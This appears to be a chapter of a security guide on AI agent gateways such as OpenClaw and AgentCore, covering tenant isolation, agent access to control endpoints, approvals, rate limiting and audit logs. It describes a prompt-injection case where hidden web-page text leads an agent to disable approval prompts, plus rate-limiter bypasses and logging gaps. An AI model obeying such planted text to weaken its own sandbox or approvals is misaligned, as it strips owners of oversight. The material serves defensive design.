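The main argument for giving each customer a separate gateway is that keeping customers apart then depends on fewer details. Saltzer and Schroeder advise minimizing the machinery that all users share, because each shared part is a possible path between them. If two customers share a gateway, a single method with the wrong scope may expose one to the other. With separate gateways, a customer who exploits that method gains admin access only to their own. None of the pairing flaws described above would by itself have given a caller access to a second gateway with different credentials.

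Separation has drawbacks, though. Someone has to update, configure and back up every gateway, and an operator with twenty of them may leave one unpatched. People on different gateways cannot work in the same session. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that completely isolated users might as well have private computers, and many teams install an agent platform because they want to share it. Separation also fails if, for example, two gateways run under one user account and a program on either can read the other's token.

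Colleagues who share a gateway need finer permissions even though most are not trying to attack each other, because they make mistakes and lose phones, and some are contractors who need access to one agent for a month. OpenClaw's named roles let an administrator limit a person's scopes, the agents they can run and what they can do in other people's sessions. A role can also require a sandbox for every new session the person creates. Each person with such a role gets a separate sandbox, and if it is unavailable, the session fails instead of running directly on the machine.

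This goes well beyond a list of permitted methods, but OpenClaw lists several kinds of access that the sandbox does not restrict. One optional execution mode runs code inside the gateway process. Some external coding agents bring their own tools, which run on the gateway's machine. A guest who may view other people's sessions sees the complete shared transcripts, including tool output. OpenClaw's *Trust model* therefore calls named roles "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

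Finer permissions are also harder to get right. OpenClaw's documentation once listed six scopes and now lists ten, along with many exceptions for files, models, GitHub accounts and sessions. Each exception lets someone do a job with less access than before, but it also adds a rule that developers have to apply on every route. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for small, simple designs because ordinary use does not reveal a mistake that lets in the wrong person.

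An operator can decide whether a user needs a separate gateway by asking what would happen if that user obtained admin. If the user is a colleague who would report it, scopes and roles are a low-effort way to make accidents rarer and a stolen device less useful. If the user is another company's employee or an anonymous member of the public, the operator could lose everything on the gateway because of a missing check, so a separate gateway is worth maintaining. Even then, the people and scripts on each gateway should have only the scopes they need. For example, a phone used for reading messages doesn't need admin.

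## Should an agent be able to call the endpoints that control it?

A scope check relies on a credential representing somebody's decision, which may not be the case when an agent uses it. Suppose an owner lets an agent change the settings of the gateway it runs on, then asks it to summarize a supplier's web page. The page contains hidden text telling AI agents to switch off approval prompts. If the model follows that text, the settings request still comes from the right process, with a valid credential and sufficient scope. The gateway can identify the calling process, but not whether the instruction came from the owner or the web page.

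### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call this kind of failure a *confused deputy*. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operators had given it permission to write to the system directory that held both the statistics and the billing records. When a customer chose the billing file for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

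The access check worked as designed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler, which ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the operators, and used the operators' authority to carry out the customer's request. Hardy concluded that systems need *capabilities*, which are references that both name an object and grant permission to use it. If customers had to supply a capability instead of a file name, they could not supply the billing file, because they would have no capability for it.

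This fix is harder to apply to agents. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a programmer could attach the customer's authority to it. A model receives the owner's request and the web page as one sequence of text, and *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) points out that the model processes both identically. When the model proposes a settings change, the platform usually has no reliable record of which part of the text prompted it. Someone or something outside the model therefore has to limit what it can change.

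### Reasons for and against access

Many owners want an agent that can maintain its own installation. OpenClaw lets an owner ask for a plugin in a Telegram chat, and the agent installs it without anyone opening a terminal. Agents can also schedule jobs, request changes to settings and ask for new agents. This helps people who run a gateway at home and do not know its settings file, or who are away from the machine. It may also help security, because an owner who can ask for an update in a chat will probably update sooner. And if owners have no supervised way to delegate maintenance, some will give the agent write access to the settings file, where nobody reviews the changes.

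The main argument against access is that a settings change can survive a restart and affect everyone who uses the gateway, whereas text planted in a web page normally affects only one conversation. The settings also include the sandbox and the approval rules, which exist partly to limit the damage a misled agent can do. Even read access carries some risk. OpenClaw reserves its settings-reading tool for owners because the configuration can expose secrets and details of the host.

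These arguments don't apply equally to every control function. A weekly reminder is easy to delete, while a disabled sandbox may go unnoticed for months. Platform developers have several options between full access and none, and they can combine them.

| Design | What a misled agent can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | Read settings, if it has a tool for that | The owner makes every change |
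| List of forbidden settings | Change anything missing from the list | Developers must review the list whenever they add a setting |
| List of permitted operations | Misuse a permitted operation | The agent cannot do useful things that developers did not foresee |
| Human approval of the exact change | Propose a harmful change that a person then approves | Someone has to be available and read the request |
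| Credentials held outside the agent | Request a harmful action from the service that holds them | The operator has another service to run and protect |

### From forbidden settings to permitted operations

OpenClaw has tried most of these designs. Its agents once had a tool that could write to any setting outside a protected list. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) reports that developers maintained the list by hand and that it fell behind as the configuration grew. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), dated ten days earlier, reported gaps in the same guard. The two advisories suggest that the design was at fault, and that adding the missing entries would have worked only until developers introduced another setting that needed protection.

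Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule. Agents could now change only a few prompt and model settings, and the settings for how they respond to mentions in chats. The tool rejected any other change before contacting the gateway. This applies deny-by-default to settings, so agents cannot change a new setting that developers forget to consider. The permitted settings still need care because they include prompts.

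The two advisories differ on severity. GitLab rates the earlier flaw as medium and notes that exploiting it required a misled model with access to an owner-only tool, so a stranger could not use it to take over a gateway remotely. OSV gives the later flaw a CVSS score of 8.8. Its advisory describes the model as "not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model, so the guard was the boundary between the model and the operator. On this view, an agent's requests do not count as the owner's just because the owner started the agent.

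OpenClaw's developers later removed the tool's ability to write any settings. The design OpenClaw documented in September 2026 lets the tool read settings and start an update that the owner has explicitly requested. By late October it could also restart the gateway and delete old rollback copies, but each of these actions requires an explicit request from the owner or a job the operator has scheduled.

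For other lasting changes, agents must request a *typed operation*, a named action with defined fields, such as creating an agent with a given name and workspace. The platform can check each field and show a person a short summary, which is harder with an arbitrary fragment of a settings file. A typed operation can still be very broad. According to OpenClaw, in late August 2026 its operation for setting a configuration value could change any setting a user could, except a short list reserved for humans and some protected fields, such as those that select the default model. OpenClaw had returned to a forbidden list, but this time a human also had to approve each change.

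### When a person has to approve

In that August design, a person had to approve every change an ordinary agent requested, using OpenClaw's operator interface. By early September, the need for approval depended on the permission mode of the agent's session:

1. The agent describes the change to OpenClaw's setup agent, a separate model run that can act only through a tool for typed operations.
2. The setup agent turns the description into a specific operation.
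3. OpenClaw checks the permission mode of the run that made the request. In Full Access, a permitted change needs no approval prompt. In a restricted mode, a human must approve it.
4. Just before making the change, OpenClaw checks that the requesting run still has the necessary authority. Separate limits, such as the sandbox, continue to apply.

Full Access here includes sessions that have it by default, so an owner may never have chosen it. Skipping the prompt is defensible because such a session can already change files and run commands unreviewed, so a prompt on the settings route alone would add little protection. But an owner who wants fewer interruptions while an agent writes code may not realize that the same mode lets it administer the gateway. If planted text leads the agent to change the gateway's settings, nobody sees the change before it takes effect.

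By late November, OpenClaw had a separate setting for whether an agent needs human approval to administer the gateway. An owner can require approval even in Full Access, or give the agent standing permission. OpenClaw warns that standing permission can let an agent make changes that enable command execution on the host, even if its own shell tool is denied. Owners should therefore treat this permission much like the admin scope.

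When a person must approve, the approval covers one exact proposal and the request expires after ten minutes. In a chat, the person presses a button or sends an approval command containing the request's identifier, and a plain "yes" has no effect. Stopping the agent's run cancels the request. If an approved settings change fails validation, the setup agent may propose one correction, which needs a new approval.

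OpenClaw ties the approval of a shell command to the command itself, the working directory, and hashes of the environment and of any files the command uses. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes. Without this check, another program could edit a script after a person approved it but before it ran. OpenClaw refuses to run a command if any of these details has changed since the approval, or if it cannot work out which files the command will use. By default, it also refuses when it cannot reach anyone to approve the command.

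A platform can use a model instead of a person to review requests. Anthropic offers a mode in which a model classifier approves or denies each tool call. This avoids waiting for a human, but if the reviewing model reads the same material as the agent, planted text could mislead it too.

OpenClaw limits that risk when an owner talks directly to the setup agent. The owner can approve in ordinary words, and OpenClaw matches clear replies against a fixed list. It may use a separate model call to interpret other replies, but that call receives only the owner's reply and the pending proposal. The model that made the proposal never decides whether the owner agreed to it. If the reply is still unclear, the change remains unapproved.

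### Permission for one exact action

An agent might also obtain approval for one action and then request another. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to take a test server out of service but presents it in a request that targets a production database server. A credential that works on both servers would not prevent this.

In KedgeFlow, the agent never holds the credential. It submits a proposal naming the action, target and parameters, and a trusted controller checks the proposal against policy. If the controller accepts the proposal, it issues a signed grant for exactly that action. The agent presents the grant to a gateway, which compares it with the actual request and marks the grant as used in a shared database. The gateway obtains a credential for the target only after these steps, then sends the request. If the target's reply is lost, the grant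 remains marked as used, because the action may already have succeeded and a retry could repeat it.

He and Yu tested whether competing clients could use a grant twice. Groups of 32 and 128 clients competed for sets of 1, 8 and 32 grants, so each group size covered 41 grants. Of the (32 + 128) × 41 = 6,560 attempts, 82 succeeded, one for each grant.

They also ran 12 attack scenarios. The gateway refused requests that had no valid grant or whose targets or parameters had been altered. When 32 copies of one request were sent simultaneously, they produced only one change. In another scenario, He and Yu deliberately gave the controller an overly permissive policy. The controller issued a valid grant for a harmful action, and the gateway carried it out.

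The implementation passed all 58 of its tests, including the one that contained these scenarios. A script stood in for the misled agent, the target was a mock system, and everything ran on one computer. The tests therefore support the gateway's logic but don't measure how the design would perform with real models and cloud services.

KedgeFlow's guarantees hold only if the attacker has not compromised the controller, signing keys, shared database, gateway, credential service or the target's own checks. Every route to the target must also go through the gateway, so an operator has to find and remove any other credentials the agent could use. Each grant covers only one action. If a service needs two of its three servers, two agents could each get permission to remove a different one and together take the service down. He and Yu leave coordinating such grants to future work.

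### Signed calls and changing tools

Rajagopalan and Rao place a check at each tool instead of one central gateway. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which sells security products. In their design, every agent and tool has its own key, and the caller signs its arguments together with a policy identifier. The receiving tool's enforcement code verifies the signature, retrieves the organization's policies and its own, and allows only what all of these policies permit. A policy can also require signed proof of an earlier step, such as proof that another tool anonymized the data before the agent exports it.

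Rajagopalan and Rao ran 174 test cases, based on 11 attack patterns, across different combinations of agent frameworks. The system blocked every attack and no legitimate operations. Signing and checking a call added about 0.2 milliseconds, far less than a typical model call takes.

A signature does not by itself solve the confused deputy problem. In one of the paper's examples, a misled model requests a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature and fails only because a policy forbids access to that kind of file. The perfect score shows that the policies covered the attacks in the test set. In a real installation, someone has to write those policies, and a missing policy adds no restrictions, so the system can fail open if someone overlooks one.

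Rajagopalan and Rao also assume that the enforcement code and the control plane, including the stored policies and keys, are intact. An agent that administers its own platform could make this assumption false, so the guarantee holds only if the agent's control calls cannot change the policies or the code that enforces them.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, addresses the case in which an agent gains a tool after it has received its credential. The agent's certificate includes a fingerprint of its approved tools:

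fingerprint = SHA-256(each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions)

When the agent requests access to something, a verifier recalculates the fingerprint from the agent's current tools. If the new fingerprint differs from the earlier one, the verifier denies access. An agent that installed a plugin through its own control endpoint would lose access until a person or organization authorized the new set of tools. Ordinary conversation does not change the fingerprint, so the agent can keep working between changes to its tools.

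Zhou tested this in a group of five agents that used Claude models. The system detected all seven attack scenarios, including an unauthorized tool, a replaced tool and an unapproved model. It detected one of them only after the run, by repeating the model's work and comparing the outputs. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs with 630 tool calls, although a sample of that size is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.3 percent. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

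The fingerprint does not stop planted text from making an agent misuse a tool it already has. Zhou's system records signed hashes of each interaction, which investigators can use to trace the planted text afterwards. For closed-source tools, the fingerprint covers only the public description, so a supplier can change the code without changing the fingerprint. A shell counts as one tool, even though it can run almost any program. Zhou assumes that none of the certificate authorities, people or organizations that issue certificates is compromised, and that whoever runs the record system does not omit or reorder entries.

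### Which agents should have access

For an agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends denying the settings tool, scheduled jobs, and the tools for starting or messaging other sessions. An agent that answers strangers' support questions loses little from these restrictions, because it rarely needs to maintain the gateway. But a personal assistant also handles untrusted content when it opens an email or a web page, and its owner may want it to do some maintenance.

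The owner of a personal assistant can let it perform operations that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as adding a reminder. A person should approve any change that installs code, widens permissions or exposes the gateway to more callers. In OpenClaw, an owner who uses Full Access has to turn on the separate approval setting to get this protection.

Owners should also check the permission mode when they return to an old session. Docker resumes a session in its stored safety mode unless the user chooses another, so permission that someone gave for one afternoon can still apply weeks later.

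The owner needs a way to control the gateway without relying on the agent, whatever access the agent has. The owner can use the command line, and OpenClaw also accepts a small set of exact commands in a private chat with the owner for restarting or repairing a gateway whose agent has stopped working. Fixed rules interpret these commands without a model. The owner must confirm any lasting change, and the commands cannot install plugins. OpenClaw accepts these chat commands only where the agent already runs without a sandbox or approval prompts. Elsewhere, the owner has to use the command line on the gateway's machine.

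## What does rate limiting protect?

Authentication and scopes determine which calls a gateway accepts, but a caller can also do harm by repeating requests. A stranger can try thousands of passwords, and a faulty agent can send the same valid request all night. A *rate limit* caps how many requests a caller may make in a given time. It slows down guessing before authentication and limits the damage and cost an admitted caller can cause afterward. A limit on guesses should count only failures, so that it doesn't hinder people who log in correctly, but a limit on cost has to count successful requests too.

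### How a gateway counts attempts

The simplest limit is a counter that resets at the start of each minute. If it allows ten failures, a guesser can make ten at 12:00:59 and ten more a second later. A *sliding window* avoids this by counting the failures in the 60 seconds before each attempt. Many systems add a *lockout*, a period in which the gateway refuses every attempt, even one with the right password.

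A gateway also needs a *key*, the attribute it uses to group attempts into separate counts. Before login, it has little information about a caller besides the network address, but a whole office may share one address and an attacker may have many. A device identity is more precise, but it works as a key only after someone has approved the device, because a stranger can generate new identities. For a browser, the gateway can use the origin of the page. It can also count each method separately, so that frequent calls to one method don't use up the limit for another.

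### OpenClaw's limits

In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* listed these defaults, among others:

| What the gateway limits | Limit | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | 10 in 60 seconds, then a 5-minute lockout | Address and type of credential |
| Failed logins from web pages | The same, including on loopback | Address, or page origin on loopback |
| Failed webhook authentication | 20 in 60 seconds, then a 60-second lockout | Address |
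| Administrative writes | 30 in 60 seconds for each method | Method, device and address |
| Restarts | 30 seconds between restarts | Gateway process |

Only wrong credentials count towards the login limit, because a client that sends no token isn't guessing. A successful login resets the count. By late November, OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* specified that a login with a device token does not reset the count of failed attempts at the shared secret. Otherwise, someone with a low-privilege device token could reset the count between guesses at the secret.

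The November documentation also describes a limit of 128 unauthenticated connections per address. This limit protects the gateway's memory more than its password. It is high enough for 100 people at one venue to connect at once through a shared address.

The limit on administrative writes, such as changing settings, installing plugins and updating the software, is meant to stop a program or agent stuck in a loop from running resource-intensive operations hundreds of times a minute. It applies after the gateway has authenticated the caller and checked its scope. OpenClaw's documentation says of this limit, "This is not a security boundary", because any caller it applies to already holds the admin scope. Such a caller can disable the sandbox with the first of its 30 calls. It can also approve another device, which then has its own count.

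The restart cooldown has a similar purpose. If a request arrives during the cooldown, the gateway delays the restart until the cooldown ends. It also merges requests that arrive close together, so a script that sends a hundred restart requests in a second does not cause a hundred restarts. A script that keeps sending requests could still restart the gateway about twice a minute, which would make the gateway hard to use.

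### How long guessing takes

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 common passwords and the owner's password is last on it. Before the fix, Oasis Security made hundreds of guesses a second from a browser, so 300 a second is a reasonable rate for a gateway with no limit. The table compares that rate with OpenClaw's default limit.

| Method | Time to try 10,000 passwords |
|---|---|
| No limit, 300 guesses a second | 33 seconds |
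| One address, 10 guesses before each lockout | About 3.5 days |
| One address, 9 guesses a minute | About 18.5 hours |
| 1,000 addresses, 10 guesses each | Less than a minute |

In the second row, the attacker needs 1,000 batches of ten guesses, separated by 999 five-minute lockouts that total 4,995 minutes. The attacker in the third row is faster because they never trigger a lockout. According to *Openclaw Gateway Authentication Blueprint*, an unofficial description of the code, the lockout begins at the tenth failure in the window. An attacker who makes only nine guesses a minute therefore needs 10,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 1,111 minutes.

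OpenClaw lets operators change both the lockout and the window, but of the two, only a longer window would slow that attacker down. With ten failures allowed per hour, an attacker making nine guesses an hour would need about 46 days, although an owner who often mistypes the password would be more likely to get locked out.

Neither setting helps much against an attacker with 1,000 addresses, who can try the whole list in a single window. The gateway could count failures from all addresses together, but then anyone could lock out every user by sending a few wrong passwords.

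A random token makes these differences irrelevant. A 128-bit token has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. At 300 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 1.8 × 10²⁸ years on average to find the right one. With no rate limit and 1,000 machines each guessing at that speed, it would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ years, more than a million billion times the age of the universe. OpenClaw generates a longer token, with 48 hexadecimal characters (192 bits), according to *access control*, an unofficial guide to its security model.

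Replacing a password with a generated token improves security far more than tightening the rate limit. The limit matters mainly where people choose their own passwords or webhook secrets.

### Where the counting goes wrong

By default, OpenClaw exempts loopback connections from the login limit so that a faulty script on the owner's machine cannot lock the owner out. This exemption helped make the browser attack possible and no longer applies to web pages. For local pages, the gateway counts failed logins separately for each page origin, because a hostile page could otherwise lock the owner out of the web interface.

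Proxies cause more trouble because the gateway sees the proxy's address instead of the caller's. A proxy usually passes on the caller's address in the X-Forwarded-For header, and each proxy in a chain adds an address to the end of the list. A caller can put false addresses at the start, so the gateway should read the list from the right and skip only the proxies it trusts.

OpenClaw used to read the leftmost address in the header. According to OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026), this let callers influence which address the limiter counted when OpenClaw ran behind some proxies. Proxies that overwrote the header, as OpenClaw recommends, prevented this. The developers fixed the problem in version 2026.2.21, but a related flaw remained. Until version 2026.3.22, remote callers could get past the limiter by forging loopback entries in the header, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026).

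OpenClaw's rule against unlisted proxies cannot detect a forwarder that relays raw connections without adding headers, because those connections look exactly like ones from a local program. Anyone who connects through such a forwarder can bypass the login limit, and OpenClaw warns operators not to use one as a security boundary for remote access.

A rate limiter can keep two counts for one client even when it sees the client's true address. An IPv4 address can also be written inside an IPv6 address, and OpenClaw's webhook limiter treated the two forms as different clients. This doubled the limit from 20 guesses a minute to 40, according to OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* (2026). The developers fixed it by converting every address to one standard form before counting.

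The order of the checks also matters. GCVE's *GHSA-5M9R-P9G7-679C* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.3.12, OpenClaw's webhook for Zalo, a messaging application, applied its limit only after accepting the secret, so wrong guesses went uncounted. The limit would have worked only against a flood of genuine messages. GitLab's *GHSA-9528-x887-j2fp* (2026) reports that the webhook for Nextcloud Talk, another chat service, had no limit on failed signatures, although the operator might have chosen a weak secret. For signed webhooks, a limit is only a partial remedy, because someone who has captured a signed message can test guesses against it on their own computer, where the gateway cannot count them.

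Simultaneous attempts can also get past a rate limit. If a gateway checks the count of failed attempts, waits for another check to finish and only then records a failure, many attempts that arrive together will all pass the first check before the count reaches the limit. GitHub describes this kind of race condition in CVE-2026-41913, which affected OpenClaw gateways that could accept Tailscale identities. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.4.4, and OpenClaw now handles failed attempts of the same type from the same address one at a time during the Tailscale check.

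Researchers kept finding gaps after that. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability intelligence, describes another way past the login limit in *OpenClaw 2026.2.25 < 2026.5.26 WebSocket Rate Limit Bypass*, which worked until late May. The limiter needed so many repairs in about four months that relying on it to protect a weak password is risky.

A limiter that works correctly can still lock out legitimate callers. If a support-ticket system and a stranger reach the gateway through the same proxy or office connection, the stranger's failed attempts may count against both. OSV's *GHSA-6rmx-gvvg-vh6j* (2026) describes a flaw that made this easier, because OpenClaw counted failures on request types its webhooks don't support. Version 2026.3.7 rejects those requests before counting. The stranger can still send wrong secrets in a supported request, so separating the two callers' addresses is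 a more complete solution.

The counts also disappear when the gateway process ends, because OpenClaw keeps them only in memory. A crash or update during a lockout therefore lets an attacker start guessing again. Two gateways don't share counts either, so if both accept the same password, an attacker can make ten guesses at each. Storing the counts in a shared database would solve both problems, but the gateway would need a rule for when the database is unavailable. Allowing logins would leave guesses unlimited during the outage, while refusing them would lock everyone out.

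### What limits can save without authentication

A rate limit cannot replace authentication, because an attacker may need only one call. If a gateway has no authentication, a stranger could enable the shell, add a timed job or install a plugin even under a limit of one call an hour.

If callers can only start runs, as in PraisonAI's older server, a limit is more useful because the harm grows with each run. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for its model Ergo. These tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and have nothing to do with access tokens. Suppose one run of a workflow reads 200,000 of them and writes 20,000:

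cost per run = 0.2 × $1 + 0.02 × $3 = $0.26

A stranger who starts a run every second would cost the owner $22,464 a day. A limit of one run a minute would cut that to at most $374, but the stranger could still start 1,440 runs a day at the owner's expense.

A rate limit also doesn't cap total spending. *API Cost Protection*, by nate at Zuplo, which sells software for controlling API traffic, cites a report in The Register about a three-developer start-up. Someone stole the start-up's key for Google's Gemini models and ran up a bill of $82,314 in 48 hours. Its usual monthly bill was about $180. Each request looked legitimate individually. A budget, which blocks further requests once spending reaches a set amount, would have limited the loss regardless of how fast the thief sent requests. In the workflow example, a budget of $20 a day would stop the stranger after 76 runs.

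The owner's own runs would stop too, unless each caller has a separate budget, which requires the platform to know who is calling. Amazon announced such budgets in December 2026 for Bedrock Gateway, a separate product from AgentCore Gateway. Companies can set a dollar limit for each user, group or application, and the gateway enforces it before a request reaches the model. The product was in restricted preview at the time, according to CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses*.

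Like other checks, a budget can fail to block requests when the service it depends on is down. Zuplo's *Budgets and Costs* warns that the company's gateway lets requests through by default when the service that measures spending is unavailable, even if the application has already exceeded its budget. Operators can choose to refuse these requests instead.

### AgentCore's limits for each caller

Amazon added rate limits to AgentCore Gateway in August 2026 for the second job, controlling callers who have already identified themselves. An operator can count requests by the caller's AWS identity, by a claim in the caller's JWT, or by the target, tool or model. AWS does not list network address among the keys it accepts. This matters less than it would in OpenClaw, because AgentCore callers normally present signatures or signed tokens, which nobody can feasibly guess.

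Operators can combine several limits, and a request must pass all of them. In an example from AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026), a group of basic users shares 100 requests a minute. One busy user could use the whole allowance, so a second limit caps each person at 20. AWS advises against counting by a value that changes with every token or request, because each new value would start a new count.

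An agent's calls to tools and models count against the user's rate limits if the agent exchanges the user's token for one that still names the user. If the agent uses its own identity, those calls don't count against the user's limits, and a user who stays within the limit for starting the agent could still cause it to make any number of calls. The operator then has to set a separate limit for the agent.

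Rate limits can cover requests, model tokens and simultaneous connections. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that one measure isn't enough because a retry loop produces many requests, a hard problem uses many tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open while sending very little.

None of these limits is exact. Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, set a limit of two requests a minute, but 14 calls in a row succeeded after a quiet period. Kamino suggests that the gateway uses a *token bucket*, in which a caller's allowance refills steadily and any unused allowance builds up. Model token use can also exceed its limit, because the true count is available only after the model has finished. With a limit of 300 tokens a minute, three calls of about 210 tokens each succeeded before the gateway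 rejected the fourth.

An operator can block a caller by setting its rate to zero, but AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says the change can take up to 30 seconds to take effect. In that time, a thief using an employee's token under a limit of 300 requests a minute could send another 150 requests, or more if unused allowance has built up. A single request might be enough to do damage.

The block is also unreliable because AgentCore's limits fail open. The gateway lets a request through if the rate limiting service is unavailable or if the gateway cannot determine a value such as the caller's role. AWS tells customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. An operator who discovers a stolen credential should revoke it or deny the caller in the access policy, and use the zero rate only as an additional measure.

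AgentCore applies rate limits before it evaluates the access policy, so a request that the policy will refuse still uses part of the allowance. If a group shares that allowance, members without permission for a tool can exhaust it for those who have permission. AWS recommends a zero rate for callers that the policy would refuse, so that the gateway rejects them before they use any of the allowance.

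## What should be logged when an agent's capabilities change?

Revoking a stolen credential stops further calls, but it does not reverse the ones the thief has already made. If one of them gave an agent a shell, the agent can keep using it after the thief has gone. The operator therefore needs an *audit log*, a lasting record of who did what, when and with what result. For any change to what an agent can do, the log should let an investigator answer five questions:

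- Who asked for the change?
- Which credential did they use?
- What changed, and what was the earlier value?
- Who approved it?
- What did the agent do afterwards?

### A sample record

Suppose Tom, who runs a company's support desk, uses a paired laptop to request shell access for the support agent. Priya, an administrator, approves the request on her phone. A platform could record the change like this:

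| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 4182 | Leaves a gap if someone deletes the record |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Lets investigators match it with other systems' records |
| Requester | Tom, through the company login | Gives the name and how the platform established it |
| Credential | Device token no. 71 | Shows which token to revoke |
| Route | WebSocket, from 10.0.4.22 | Separates this request from a chat command or file edit |
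| Requesting agent | None | Identifies the agent and run if an agent asked |
| Target | Support agent, shell tool | Shows whose abilities changed |
| Old and new value | Off → on | Shows the change itself |
| Settings version | 9f2c → 41ab | Gives short hashes of all the settings before and after |
| Approval | Priya, approval no. 310 | Links to a separate approval record |
| Result | Applied at 09:14:09 | Separates a completed change from a refused or failed one |

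The requester and the credential need separate fields because a thief could use a credential stored on a stolen laptop. The record identifies the token by its number so that the log does not reveal the token itself.

An investigator can use the settings hashes to detect changes that the record omits. If the investigator applies the listed change to a backup of the old settings and gets a hash that differs from the recorded one, the request must have changed something else too.

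The approval needs its own record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends an email after a confirmation in the agent's own chat interface, but the server that issues permissions has no matching permission in its log. The agent's record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. Zhao concludes that the email contradicts the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete. The service that checks approvals should likewise record Priya's approval, with a hash of the exact change, although this record cannot show whether she understood the change.

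The platform can include the settings version in every later record of a tool call, since a record of the change can't list what the agent will do afterward. An investigator can then search for a version, such as "41ab", and find every tool call the agent made under those settings.

The code that saves the settings should write this record, whichever route the request took. According to OSV, an OpenClaw chat command saved changes without going through the administrators' settings method, so a log written only by that method would have missed them. An MCP client should also log any change in a server's tool list.

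**Refused attempts** need the same fields, plus the reason for the refusal. OpenClaw once failed to log wrong passwords from local web pages, so an owner had no record of an attack in progress. If the caller has not authenticated, the log should mark any name in the request as unverified. The log should leave out the wrong password, which is often the right one with a typo. To keep a stranger from filling the log, the platform can combine identical refusals into one record with a count and the first and last times.

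### What OpenClaw's ledger keeps

OpenClaw keeps an audit ledger in the gateway's database. The ledger is on by default because, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, a log turned on after an incident is no use in explaining that incident.

OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes records of agent runs, tool actions and messages. OpenClaw records runs and tool actions by default, but messages only if the operator turns them on. The ledger holds metadata such as the time, agent, run, tool name and outcome, but never prompts, message text, tool arguments, file names or command output. After Tom's change, an investigator could see that the support agent used its shell at 09:20 and that the command succeeded, but not which command it was.

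The ledger may not show who started a run either. OpenClaw can store more about a run's caller, but this setting is off by default. Even with it on, callers who use the shared token or password remain unattributed, and a paired device does not count as a person. A user who logs in through a trusted proxy or Tailscale can appear as a person, under a pseudonym.

OpenClaw's gateway puts each record in a queue and writes it to the database later, so an agent doesn't have to wait for the ledger. If the queue fills up, the storage fails or a shutdown takes too long, the gateway drops records and logs a warning. If the gateway crashes, it can lose whatever was still in the queue.

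The ledger keeps records for 30 days, up to 100,000 rows. Each run and each tool action produces two rows, one at the start and one at the end, so a run with 20 tool actions takes 42 rows. The ledger has room for about 2,380 such runs, or 79 a day over 30 days. A gateway with 800 such runs a day would reach the row limit in about three days.

OpenClaw warns that in its audit ledger, "Absence of a row proves nothing". The action may never have happened, or the gateway may have dropped the row, deleted it after 30 days or never been triggered to write it. For example, some plugins send messages by a path that the ledger does not cover. OpenClaw also says that one of its commands runs an agent in a temporary folder and, by default, deletes the folder and the audit records in it afterwards.

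Auditors make a related distinction between *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened, and *completeness*, meaning that the log includes every event. A missing record is evidence that an event didn't happen only if the log is complete for that period. In another part of Zhao's case, the permission server has lost an hour of its log. A missing permission for an email from that hour therefore doesn't show that the email was unauthorized, and Zhao classes the question as undecidable.

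OpenClaw stores people's approval decisions in a separate table, also for 30 days, and they don't go through the queue, so they are better protected than records of ordinary activity. However, an action that needed no approval, for instance because the session had full access, leaves no row in that table.

### Where OpenClaw records changes to settings

None of the ledger's three families covers changes to settings, so the ledger would have no row for Tom's change. If an agent had made the change with a tool, the ledger would record the tool's name but not the setting.

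The gateway has most of the information that should be logged when it saves a change. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* explains that a caller editing existing settings must supply the hash of the version it read, and that the reply to a partial update lists the settings that changed, without their values. But the list goes to the caller, and if the caller is an intruder, investigators can't rely on them to keep it.

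The gateway's ordinary log may hold a lasting trace of a change. The code change *fix(config): log config overwrite audits* made OpenClaw log a line each time it replaces an existing settings file. The line gives the file's hash before and after, the location of a backup and usually the number of changed settings, but not the caller or the credential. By default, OpenClaw deletes its dated log files after 24 hours, so the line for a change made on Friday evening may be gone by Monday. An operator can instead set a fixed log file, which OpenClaw archives by size.

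The backup can show what changed, unless later changes have replaced it. OpenClaw also saves some rejected settings next to the active file, according to OpenClaw's *Config*, and these can be evidence of a failed attempt. But direct edits to the file bypass the code that writes the log line. Splunk's audit logs also omit changes made directly to configuration files on disk, according to Splunk's *Tracking configuration changes with audit logs*. A gateway could narrow this gap by logging the file's hash whenever it loads new settings, although the hash would not identify who edited the file.

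In read-only mode, OpenClaw does not write its own settings and takes them from an external deployment system. If that system uses version control, its history can show who changed each line, the old and new values, and who reviewed the change. The gateway does not write this history, so an intruder on the gateway cannot easily alter it. However, the owner can no longer change settings from a chat or the web interface.

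After a suspected intrusion, OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells operators to read the logs and transcripts and to review recent changes to the network address, authentication, chat policies, tools and plugins. Because some of this evidence lasts only a day, they should copy the logs, database and settings backups early. Shutting the gateway down normally also gives it a chance to save queued records, which a forced stop can destroy.

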